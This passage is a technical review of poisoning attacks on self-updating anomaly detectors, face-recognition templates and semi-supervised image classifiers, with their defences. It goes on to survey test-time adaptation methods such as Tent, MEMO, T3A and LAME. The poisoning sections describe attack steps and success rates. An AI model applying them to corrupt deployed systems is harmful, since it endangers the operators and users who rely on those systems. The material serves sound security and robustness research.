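With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is about 0.058 radii, barely more than before. But the operator can only measure false alarms on points known to be benign. Kloft and Laskov used a held-out set of clean traffic in their experiments. If such a set was collected before a genuine shift, a detector that correctly follows the shift will also start to reject the old points, so the safeguard may switch off updates just when they are useful.

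They tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of real exploit. The exploits lay very close to normal traffic, only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball. At such distances, unlimited memory would have protected the detector very little. According to the formula, an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get these exploits accepted. The theory was quite accurate for one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, as the simulated attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%.

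Kloft and Laskov point out that a share of this size would be very hard for an attacker to supply on a highly visible site. On a site with little traffic, it might be a few dozen requests a day. The ceiling protects a detector only to the extent that its operator can stop one sender from supplying much of the data it learns from.

### Face templates that update themselves

A face-recognition lock stores a template made from features of a few enrolment photographs, and opens for any face whose features are close enough. Faces age and people grow beards, so some systems add newly accepted samples to the template. Apple's Face ID can do this after a successful unlock. An attacker can exploit these updates by presenting a series of altered faces until the lock accepts the attacker's own, unaltered face.

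In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues recognised this as the same problem. Their system averaged the features of ten enrolment images per person and updated the average with each accepted sample that was similar enough. The optimal attack was again a series of points on the straight line from the victim's average to the attacker's, each as far along as the update rule allowed.

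They photographed 40 people with a webcam and simulated all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. The system initially accepted about 1% of impostors' images. With a fixed window, it accepted 10% to 20% of the attacker's images after five attack samples, and nearly half for most victims after ten. It still accepted the victim about as often as before during the first five samples, so the victim would have had little reason to complain. By the tenth, it accepted most victims markedly less often. Unlimited memory slowed the attack, but the attacker's acceptance rate still rose significantly within a few samples.

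In this experiment, updating the template required a closer match than opening the lock. Biggio and colleagues set the update threshold so that no impostor in their validation images could trigger an update. For most people, it also blocked every genuine update, so the system could not adapt to them. The strict threshold still did not prevent the attack, because an attacker who knows the threshold can craft inputs that just meet it.

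The recognition system was weak by later standards, and the attacker knew everything about it and supplied every update. The group relaxed some of these conditions in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), where the attack also worked with several templates per person, with other matching methods and with an attacker who knew less about the system.

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) applied the attack to deep networks and assumed a more realistic attacker, who has one photograph of the victim, doesn't know the stored template, and can only show a face to the camera. The attacker wears a disguise that places their face between their own and the victim's in feature space, and changes it as the accepted region grows. Because the attacker can't see where that region ends, some attempts fail, and a real system might lock after several failures.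 The researchers therefore used data from other people to estimate how far each step could go without being rejected.

They tested three networks on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, adding the disguises to photographs digitally. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised images. In their white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network and the update rule but still not the template, over 70% of attacks succeeded with fewer than ten injected samples. The speed of an attack depended strongly on how the system compared a new face with the stored samples. The table gives the range of success rates over the three networks.

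| Comparison with the template | After 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, with recent samples weighted more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The first two rows show the same effect as the moving ball, this time in the feature space of a deep network. Giving recent samples more weight helps a template keep up with changes in its owner's face, but it also raised the attack's success rate after three samples from at most 20% to at least 55%. In the third row, a new face only has to be near one stored sample, so each accepted sample adds a new ball around itself. Averaging doesn't dilute the sample's effect, so the attacker can advance by up to a full radius at each step instead of a small fraction of one.

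About 15% of attacks succeeded in the black-box setting, where the attacker doesn't know the network and has to prepare the disguises on a different one. Most failures happened because the system never accepted the disguised face.

Because these systems kept all the old samples, they still recognised the victim almost as well as before, which makes the attack hard to notice. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that this also undermines Kloft and Laskov's safeguard. False rejections barely rise, and a personal device has no held-out images of the owner's face with which to measure them.

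They proposed checking the direction of updates instead. An attacker has to move the template towards one particular face, so successive attack samples lie in roughly the same direction from the owner's average. For each new sample x, the check computes the difference between the average and x, then the cosine of the angle between this difference and the previous one. A cosine close to 1 means that two consecutive updates moved the template in nearly the same direction.

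The threshold has to balance missed attacks against blocked honest updates. Lovisotto and colleagues reported error rates of between 7% and 14% when the threshold made both errors equally common (the equal error rate). The rates were highest for owners wearing glasses, especially sunglasses, which also shift the features in a consistent direction. The check detected more than 99% of attacks by the second injected sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own images. Blocking an honest update by mistake does little harm, since the owner can still unlock the device.

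The results may be too favourable, though. Real ageing moves a face steadily in one direction, which the check treats as suspicious. The test for ageing used photographs from within a three-year span, in random order, so it would show little of that steady movement. The attack was also not designed to evade the check. An attacker who knew about the check could presumably make the steps less regular, though the attack would then progress more slowly.

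### Poisoned training sets without labels

These attacks all work by shifting an average. Modern self-training changes a whole network, and no simple formula gives the effect of one input. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can manipulate such a network through unlabelled inputs too. The victim trains an image classifier once, on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones collected from the internet. The attacker can add images to the unlabelled set but can't label them, and wants the finished classifier to assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class.

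Simply adding the chosen image does not work, because the network will probably give it the correct pseudo-label. Carlini's attack also adds a chain of images that leads to it from a labelled example of the wrong class. In the basic version, each image in the chain is a blend,

(1 − t) × (labelled example) + t × (chosen image)

with t between 0 and 1. The network learns the labelled example early and gives the same label to the nearest blend. It then trains on that pseudo-label, which makes it more likely to give the label to the next blend, and so on. In one run, the network had learned the labelled end of the chain after 10 passes through the data, and the chosen image changed class after about 80.

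The attack exploits the usual justifications for self-training. The cluster assumption places the decision boundary where inputs are sparse, and the chain of images fills the sparse region between the chosen image and the wrong class. Kumar and colleagues showed that pseudo-labels can follow inputs that change in small steps, which the chain provides. If the chain has too few images near its end, the label spreads most of the way and then stops.

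Carlini tested three leading training methods on three image datasets, making eight attempts for each combination of method, dataset and share of poisoned data. When 0.1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned, 67% of attempts made the classifier give the chosen image the intended wrong label. At 0.5%, 91% did. The classifiers remained as accurate as before on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. These attempts required the attacker to know one of the labelled training images. Without that knowledge, and with 1% of the data poisoned, about half of attempts produced the intended label and the rest produced a different wrong one.

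Eight attempts is a small sample. In a larger experiment with 1,600 pairs of images and shortened training, 51% of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from about 25% when the intended label was "horse" to 85% for "bird" or "cat". It also varied a lot between images, and Carlini found no explanation for why some were easier to attack.

More accurate training methods were more vulnerable to the attack. It succeeded over 80% of the time against the three leading methods, but rarely against four older ones, including Lee's original pseudo-labels, which reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini deliberately weakened the leading methods, the attack succeeded less often. He hypothesises that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including poisoned data, but concedes that he may have unintentionally tailored the attack to recent methods. More labelled images made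 some methods less vulnerable, but not others. With 4,000 labels instead of 40, the attack's success rate on small photographs fell from five in eight to one in eight against one method, but stayed at seven in eight against the most accurate method.

In one experiment, Carlini tested a situation similar to that of a deployed model. He trained a network on half of the unlabelled data, gave its parameters to the attacker, and then continued training on the other half, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. A grey-box attacker like this one knows a model's design and starting parameters but not how the parameters change afterwards. The attacker could therefore begin the chain at an image that the network already put in the wrong class and that was very close to the chosen image. The shorter chain worked quickly, and 8 of 10 attacks succeeded. From 2023 onwards, researchers attacked networks that adapt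 during use.

A person could stop the attack by checking every unlabelled image, but there would then be little reason not to label the images as well. Carlini's first automatic defence grouped similar images and removed the largest cluster, which caught the simple blends. But it depends on a similarity measure that the attacker can't get around, and smoother blends made by an image generator would escape the simplest checks.

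His better defence tracks how predictions change during training. The prediction for an ordinary image is influenced by many other images, but within a chain the influence comes mainly from neighbouring images, so each prediction repeats the changes in the one before it. Carlini recorded the network's prediction for every unlabelled image after each pass through the data. He then compared each image's sequence of changes with those of other images one pass later, and averaged the squared difference over the five closest matches. Ordinary images typically scored around 0.02, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. When the attack had worked, this score separated the two groups perfectly in all the settings he tested. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also wrongly removed 0.1% of the others.

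The ordinary images that came closest to removal were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them did little harm. The defence roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the network has to train again after the removal. Carlini expected later attacks to defeat it. The defence also needs a fixed dataset and a record of many passes over it. A deployed model that updates only once on each input, as it arrives, produces no such record.

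## Adapting whole networks at test time, 2016 to 2021

The simplest way to adapt a deep network during use is to replace some averages it stored during training with averages taken from the new inputs, which requires no pseudo-labels.

### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015 to speed up training. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network, called activations, so that the next layer receives them in a familiar range. For one activation x, the layer computes

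x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

μ and σ² are the activation's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns with its other weights. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. Afterwards, engineers usually freeze them at their averages over the training data, so that the prediction for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

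When the data shift, the frozen statistics no longer match the inputs. In the two-class example, training inputs at 0 and 10 give μ = 5 and σ = 5, so normalisation puts the classes at −1 and 1, with the boundary at 0. After a sudden shift of +6, the old statistics put the new inputs at 0.2 and 2.2, and the model labels them all B. Recomputing the statistics from a balanced batch of the new inputs gives μ = 11 and σ = 5, which puts the classes back at −1 and 1. This corrects a sudden shift of any size, including the one that made the prototype update collapse, because computing the statistics doesn't require assigning inputs to classes.

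The correction assumes that the batch has roughly the same mix of classes as the training data. If 90% of a batch belongs to B, the batch mean lies only one unit from B's centre, and any B input more than one unit from that centre in A's direction gets the wrong label. If the whole batch belongs to B, about half of the inputs get the wrong label.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed replacing the statistics in every batch normalization layer. They suspected that a network's weights store what it has learned about the labels, while the statistics store what is specific to one source of images. In a pilot experiment, a linear classifier given only the means and variances of small batches could tell almost perfectly which of two image collections each batch came from. The accuracy gains were modest, however, with the average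 rising from 75.5% to 76.7% on a benchmark of 31 kinds of object photographed in three settings.

### The corruption benchmarks

The method looked much more useful once researchers tried it on corrupted images. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which they made from the test images of two standard collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of very small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs. They applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions change the images but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

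Researchers often report results on ImageNet-C as mean corruption error (mCE). For each kind of corruption, they divide the model's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the ratios. A model that makes as many mistakes as AlexNet therefore has an mCE of 100%.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced the statistics of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with those of the corrupted images. The network's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard networks they tried improved, often by about ten points of mCE. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) independently used the same idea in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* and reached an mCE of 60.28%.

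A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues also tried mixing them with the old ones:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_train + n/(N + n) × μ_batch

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how many images' worth of trust the training statistics get. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of only 1/17, but even that cut the mCE to 71.4%. Without any mixing, a batch needs about eight images to beat the frozen statistics, and improvements beyond 32 to 64 images are minor.

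These gains suggest that the features a network relies on survive in a corrupted image and mostly need rescaling. New statistics don't help where the features are inadequate. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, Schneider and colleagues still measured an error above 99%.

The method also needs the whole batch to share the same shift. With all the corruptions shuffled together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. If there is no systematic shift to correct, the sampling noise in a batch can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely imitates the original, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 62.0% to 58.3%.

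Nado and colleagues also pointed out that the method is transductive, since each prediction now depends on the other inputs in the batch. To avoid this, they stored the statistics of the first batch from each kind of corruption and reused them for all later ones, which reduced performance only slightly. However, every later prediction then depends on that first batch.

### Training on an auxiliary task

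New statistics leave the network's weights unchanged. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that also changes the weights, using a task that needs no human labels. The system rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. The network has shared lower layers and two branches, one for the classes and one for the angle, and learns both tasks during ordinary training. When a test image arrives, the system takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, using randomly altered copies of that image, and then classifies it. The standard version discards these changes before the next image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the result.

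Because the true angle is known, training on it can't reinforce the model's own wrong guesses as self-training does. But better rotation prediction may not mean better classification. Sun and colleagues proved, for a simplified (convex) model, that a small enough step on the auxiliary task lowers the classification loss whenever the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. Their deep network behaved much the same way. Across 75 corrupted test sets, the correlation between gradient alignment and improvement in classification was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one.

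At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, the online version made fewer errors on 13 of the 15 corruption types than a method trained with the entire unlabelled test set. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the online version being free to forget the training distribution, whereas the other method had to find features that suited both the training and test distributions. The standard version also reduced the error on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set with a subtle, unidentified shift, from 16.7% to 15.9%. The set has only 2,000 images, so the difference is 16 images.

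Predicting rotation is a poor task for some images. Aeroplanes photographed against the sky often have no obvious right way up, and black margins in some video frames revealed the angle. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced rotation with filling in hidden parts of the image. But any such auxiliary task has to be part of the original training, so an operator can't add it to a finished model.

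### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed that requirement. Their method needs only a trained network with normalisation layers and a stream of inputs, and it trains on the entropy of the network's own predictions. For one input, with probability p_c for class c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, and a 99/1 prediction has 0.06. Tent first discards the stored normalisation statistics, then repeats four steps:

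1. It runs a batch through the network, normalising each layer with the batch's own mean and variance, and outputs the predictions.
2. It computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch.
3. It takes one gradient step that lowers this average, changing only the scales γ and shifts β in the normalisation layers.
4. It keeps the new γ and β and moves on to the next batch.

The step comes after the predictions, so each batch affects the answers for later batches but not, through γ and β, its own.

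Updating only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, is important because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. That solution is harder to reach by adjusting a few parameters that the whole batch shares. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update every parameter, it never did better than the unadapted network.

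Tent minimizes entropy because confident predictions are more often right and because corruption makes predictions less confident. Across 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, Tent usually lowered both the entropy and the true loss. The two changes were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.22, so a large fall in entropy does not reliably indicate a large improvement in the model.

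The table gives their original error rates at the highest severity. All the methods below the first two rows use test-batch statistics.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time training with an auxiliary task | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Test-batch statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Confident hard pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

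Tent gained 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, 23.5 from the new statistics and 3 from minimising entropy. Minimising entropy contributed more on ImageNet-C, where it cut the error from 49.9% to 44.0% in one pass. This was a record at the time, ahead of networks specially trained to withstand corruption.

Tent failed on harder shifts. When a network trained on street-view house numbers was moved to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of that network's guesses were wrong at the start, so making it more confident in them was unlikely to help. Tent also did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-V2.

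### Entropy as a kind of pseudo-label

Tent never assigns a label, but it is close to self-training. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, write the loss for soft pseudo-labels as −Σ p_teacher log p_student. This becomes the entropy if the teacher is always identical to the student, so they describe entropy minimisation as soft pseudo-labelling with a teacher that updates instantly.

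The method works because of that instant update. The soft labels that did badly in Kumar and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed while the network trained. In Tent, the label changes with the prediction, so the network can lower the loss by making both more extreme.

To compare the options, take two classes and let s be the score of the guessed class minus the score of the other. The slope of each loss with respect to s gives the strength with which training pushes s upwards:

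| Probability of the guessed class | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard label | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Robust hard label (q = 1) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Training on hard labels has the strongest effect on the least certain inputs, where the model's guess is most likely to be wrong. The entropy loss has its strongest effect at a probability of about 82% and almost none near 50%. But every loss in the table except the fixed soft label pushes the model towards its current guess, even when that guess is wrong.

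Rusak and colleagues proposed the robust version to cope with wrong labels. It replaces the usual loss, −log p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the guessed class and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes the usual loss, and for larger q it multiplies a guess's influence on the update by p^q. With two classes, this at most halves the influence, because p is at least 0.5. With 1,000 classes, the leading class may have a probability of only 5%, and with q = 1 such a guess has a twentieth of its usual influence. The robust loss consistently beat entropy minimisation on datasets the size of ImageNet. Their best result on ImageNet-C was an mCE of 22.0%, although their procedure may go over the test images several times, while Tent's online figure comes from a single pass.

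In *Test Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to search a wide class of functions for the loss that made adaptation work best. It found a loss very close to Tent's entropy, with the scores first divided by a constant.

Their explanation starts from the loss used in training. Many such losses have the form f(h) − y · h, where h is the vector of scores and y is the label. The conjugate pseudo-label is the gradient of f at h, which is the label for which the current scores would already be optimal. For the standard classification loss, f(h) = log Σ exp(h_c), and its gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities. Putting that in place of y gives

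log Σ exp(h_c) − Σ p_c h_c = −Σ p_c log p_c

which is the entropy. A different training loss leads to a different answer. For the squared loss with labels of ±1, f(h) = ½h², the conjugate label is h itself, and the adaptation loss is −½h², which pushes every score away from zero. A hard label would instead pull a score of 3 back to 1. This is the setting in which *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* found that hard labels failed and conjugate labels succeeded.

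None of these losses penalises putting every input in one class. SHOT (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) does, because it minimises the average entropy of the predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction. With two classes, A and B, labelling a whole batch as B with full confidence scores 0, while splitting it evenly between A and B with full confidence scores −0.69, which is better. But if nearly all the inputs really are B, the second term pushes the model to label some of them A.

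SHOT also takes pseudo-labels from prototypes that it recomputes from the new data, and it retrains all the layers below the last one. Wang and colleagues note that SHOT needs several passes over the data, so it suits a collected set of inputs better than a live stream. Updating that many layers can help when the shift is large. On a benchmark that trains on rendered 3D models and tests on real photographs, Tent cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and to 39.6% when it updated the same layers as SHOT.

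### Networks without batch normalisation

Transformers, which have replaced older designs in much of image recognition, typically use layer normalisation. It computes the mean and variance from a single input's own activations, so there are no stored statistics that could go out of date. Most of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C came from replacing such statistics, so that gain is unavailable here. Entropy minimisation can still adjust the scales and shifts, and Rusak and colleagues report that it works on vision transformers. Inputs in the same batch no longer affect one another directly, but each can still affect later predictions through the updated parameters.

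Dropping batch normalisation does not remove the underlying problem. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it, and these had an mCE of about 72%, better than the frozen original (76.7%) but much worse than the original with new statistics (62.2%). They suggest that the shift still occurs inside such networks but is harder to correct.

Larger training sets have reduced the need for the correction. A network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 45.7% without adaptation, and replacing its statistics slightly worsened this to 47.3%. Its training data presumably included many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures.

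By 2026, according to Niu and colleagues, researchers were also adapting prompts, small add-on modules, inputs and the full set of weights. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, still describe entropy minimisation as the standard objective, but they consider it unstable over long streams and so add a few real labels. With at most one label for every two batches of 64 images, their method had an average error of 57.2% on ImageNet-K, a benchmark of natural shift, compared with 58.0% for the best earlier method, which used twice as many labels. These figures aren't comparable with Tent's because the images and the supervision differ, but they show that natural shifts remain difficult even with a few labels.

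### One input at a time

Tent improves by letting inputs influence one another's predictions. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) avoids this by adapting to each input separately. It makes up to 64 randomly altered copies of an image, averages the network's predictions for them, and takes one gradient step on all the parameters to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image and restores the old parameters.

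Minimising the entropy of the average prediction trains the network to give all the copies the same label. If the network confidently labels half the copies "cat" and half "dog", each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is 50/50 and has an entropy of 0.69. MEMO can lower that entropy only by shifting the average towards one label.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-C using ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer designed for robustness. The transformer evidently kept some batch normalisation layers. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE).

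| Method | Other inputs that affect a prediction | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 76.7% | 49.4% |
| Statistics adjusted with one image | None | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| MEMO | None | 69.9% | 40.6% |
| Tent, reset after each batch | The same batch of 64 | 64.7% | – |
| Test-batch statistics | The same batch of 256 | 61.6% | 44.3% |
| Tent, never reset | The same batch and all earlier ones | 54.4% | 46.8% |

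For ResNet-50, the methods that let more inputs influence a prediction were more accurate, and resetting Tent after each batch lowered its accuracy by about ten points. For the transformer, MEMO was the most accurate, although it let the fewest inputs influence each prediction. MEMO also cut the transformer's error on ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 69.8%, while continuous Tent raised it to 82.1%. The images in ImageNet-A have no corruption in common, so a batch of them contains little information that would help with any one image.

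Since MEMO restores the parameters each time, a hostile input can spoil only its own prediction, and the same is true of the standard version of test-time training. But with 64 copies, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.025 seconds for adjusting the statistics with one image. Using four copies cut the time to 0.10 seconds and kept much of the benefit. In early trials where Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate instead of resetting the parameters, the network tended to end up giving every image the same label with complete confidence.

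## Updating only the class representations, 2021 to 2026

Changing the weights inside a network changes the features of every later input, so one bad update can affect all the classes. More cautious methods freeze the layers that compute features and update only the class representations. These methods need little computation, and an operator can undo the changes by restoring the original vector for each class.

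### T3A

Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, introduced a method called T3A. It keeps a set of features for each class, called the support set, and works as follows:

1. Each support set starts with one entry, the class's row of weights in the last layer, rescaled to length 1.
2. When a batch arrives, the original last layer assigns each input to a class. T3A rescales the input's feature to length 1 and adds it to that class's set.
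3. In each set, T3A keeps only the M entries with the lowest entropy, as measured by the original last layer.
4. The average of each set becomes the new prototype, and each input in the batch gets the class whose prototype gives it the highest score.

In step 2, the original last layer assigns the labels, no matter how far the prototypes have moved. A wrong label can therefore distort a prototype, but it can't cause more wrong labels to enter the sets.

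Besides removing noise, the entropy filter can also correct mislabelling after a sudden shift. In the two-class example, a shift of +6 puts A's inputs at 6 and B's at 16, and the original classifier labels them all B. If B's set keeps every feature, its average approaches 11 and A's inputs stay mislabelled, as they did with the simple prototype update. With the filter, the inputs at 6 are dropped from B's set once M inputs have arrived at 16, because they are close to the old boundary and so have the highest entropy. Only inputs at 16 remain in the set, so B's prototype is 16. A's is still 0, which puts the boundary at 8 and A's inputs back in class A.

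By the same reasoning, T3A can handle sudden shifts of up to 10 units, twice the limit for the simple update. It can't handle much larger shifts even if they are gradual, because the original classifier eventually labels everything B and A's prototype stays near 0. The simple update can follow a slow drift over any distance, but it relies on labels from prototypes that have already moved.

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four collections of images from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out. With ResNet-50, T3A raised average accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%. It also raised the average for each of ten pretrained networks, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. They chose M using only the training sources, as an operator would have to.

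These gains are small compared with what updating the last layer could achieve. When Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained only that layer with correct labels from the new source, accuracy on one of the collections, VLCS, rose from 72.5% to 82.9%. Retraining the whole network gave 84.7%. T3A gained only 2.3 points on VLCS, so the missing labels limited accuracy there more than the frozen features did.

### Asking the neighbours

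*Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (Jang, Chung and Chung, 2022) introduced TAST, a method meant to get better labels from the same support sets. TAST finds the stored features closest to a new input, classifies each by its nearest prototype, and uses the share of votes for each class as the input's pseudo-label. It also adds 20 small, randomly initialised modules on top of the frozen network, trains them on these pseudo-labels for one to three steps per batch, and averages their predictions.

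With the smaller ResNet-18 on the same four collections, T3A averaged 65.38%. Using neighbours without the modules gave 65.81%, and the full method gave 66.39%. Using a single module gave 65.28%, so part of the improvement comes from averaging many random modules.

The results on corrupted images were very different. The table shows error rates, including those of TAST-BN, a variant that uses neighbour-based labels to update the batch normalisation layers.

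| Method | What it updates | Four collections | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 35.8% | 29.1% | 60.4% |
| T3A | Prototypes | 34.6% | 26.7% | 58.3% |
| TAST | Prototypes and added modules | 33.6% | 26.6% | 60.7% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 37.2% | 14.0% | 39.0% |
| TAST-BN | Normalisation layers | 33.9% | 13.1% | 37.8% |

Tent made the network worse on the four collections but halved its error on CIFAR-10-C, where T3A barely helped. Most of Tent's gain on such images comes from replacing outdated normalisation statistics, which T3A keeps because it freezes the feature extractor.

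Moving the prototypes cannot separate classes whose features overlap. Suppose noise spreads class A's features evenly from 0 to 8 and class B's from 4 to 12. If the classes are equally common, every boundary between 4 and 8 mislabels a quarter of the inputs, and any other boundary mislabels more. Recomputing the features might separate the classes again.

Jang and colleagues also warn that their prototypes may be poor when there are many classes and small batches, because each prototype then averages few features.

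### Adjusting a batch's predictions

Adaptation can leave even the prototypes unchanged and alter only the output. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation methods on a range of pretrained models and realistic conditions. The methods worked well only under narrow conditions, and sometimes failed catastrophically when their hyperparameters had been tuned for different ones. Boudiaf and colleagues therefore proposed a deliberately conservative method called LAME.

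LAME takes the probabilities q_i that the model gives each input i in a batch and looks for adjusted probabilities z_i that minimise

Σ KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − Σ w_ij z_i · z_j

KL measures how far the adjusted probabilities are from the original ones. The second sum runs over pairs of inputs, and w_ij is large when their features are similar, so it rewards similar inputs for having similar predictions. LAME solves this by repeating a simple step,

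new z_i(c) ∝ q_i(c) × exp(Σ_j w_ij z_j(c))

until the objective hardly changes. Here z_i(c) is the probability of class c for input i.

Suppose the model gives an input a 40% probability of class A, and its two neighbours, each with w = 1, have a 90% probability of A. After one step, the input's probability of A is 77%. If the neighbours are wrong, the same update can make a correct prediction wrong. And if a whole group of similar inputs has the same confident wrong label, as A's inputs do after the +6 shift, LAME can't correct the labels because the neighbours agree.

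LAME keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so its mistakes can't accumulate. It also suits models whose parameters an operator can't change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* notes that methods for such models have to rely on general constraints on the predictions, such as agreement between neighbours.

### Uneven batches

Joint prediction suits few-shot learning, where each class has only a handful of labelled examples, because the unlabelled inputs can outnumber the labelled ones. It often includes an assumption about how common each class is. Standard few-shot tests give every class the same number of unlabelled images, and several transductive methods assume this balance. Some force the predicted classes to be equal in size, and others add the entropy term from SHOT, which favours an even split.

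If 90 of the 100 inputs in a batch belong to class B, a method that must assign 50 to each of the two classes will mislabel at least 40. This problem would not show up on a benchmark with equally sized classes.

A method can instead estimate the mix of classes from the batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes such a correction in a method called ROID. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over the batch to get p̂, then smooths this estimate:

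p̄ = (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γN)

where N is the number of classes and γ sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and γ = 0.5, an estimated mix of 10% and 90% becomes 30% and 70%. Weighting the predictions by p̄ then favours the more common class, though less strongly than the raw estimate would. But the estimate comes from the same predictions that need correcting. After the +6 shift, the model would estimate that every input belongs to B.

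### Class representations from text

CLIP takes its class representations from text, so it needs no last layer trained on the task. Its training pulls the feature of each image towards the feature of its caption and away from those of other captions. If t_c is the text feature of a phrase for class c, such as "a photo of a lily", an image with feature z gets

p(c) ∝ exp(cos(z, t_c) / τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ is typically 0.01. Such a small τ makes CLIP very sensitive. With two classes, a difference in similarity of only 0.05 gives a probability of 99.3%.

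The text can be a poor match for the images, and test images can help correct it. Researchers usually measure the improvement on ten datasets that cover flowers, textures, pets, cars, human actions, everyday objects, food, scenes, aircraft and satellite images. Wording alone affects the results. In Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, CLIP's average accuracy was 63.58% with one phrase per class and 64.59% when several phrases were averaged for each class.

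### Feature caches

TDA, which Karmanov and colleagues published in 2024, caches a few image features for each class. It assigns each new feature to the class CLIP predicts and adds it to the cache if that class has room. Otherwise, the new feature replaces the class's stored feature with the highest prediction entropy, provided its own is lower.

To classify an image, TDA adds a bonus to a class's CLIP score for each stored feature of that class. The bonus is α exp(−β(1 − x)), where x is the similarity between the stored feature and the new image's feature. With β = 5, a stored feature with a similarity of 0.9 adds about 4.5 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.6. TDA also keeps a separate cache of moderately uncertain images, which it uses to lower the scores of classes that those images probably don't belong to.

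Huang and colleagues reran TDA on the ten datasets and measured an average accuracy of 67.97%, compared with 65.64% for CLIP. Nearly two thirds of the total improvement came from the satellite images, where accuracy rose from 47.69% to 62.51%. On everyday objects, flowers, food and pets, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points.

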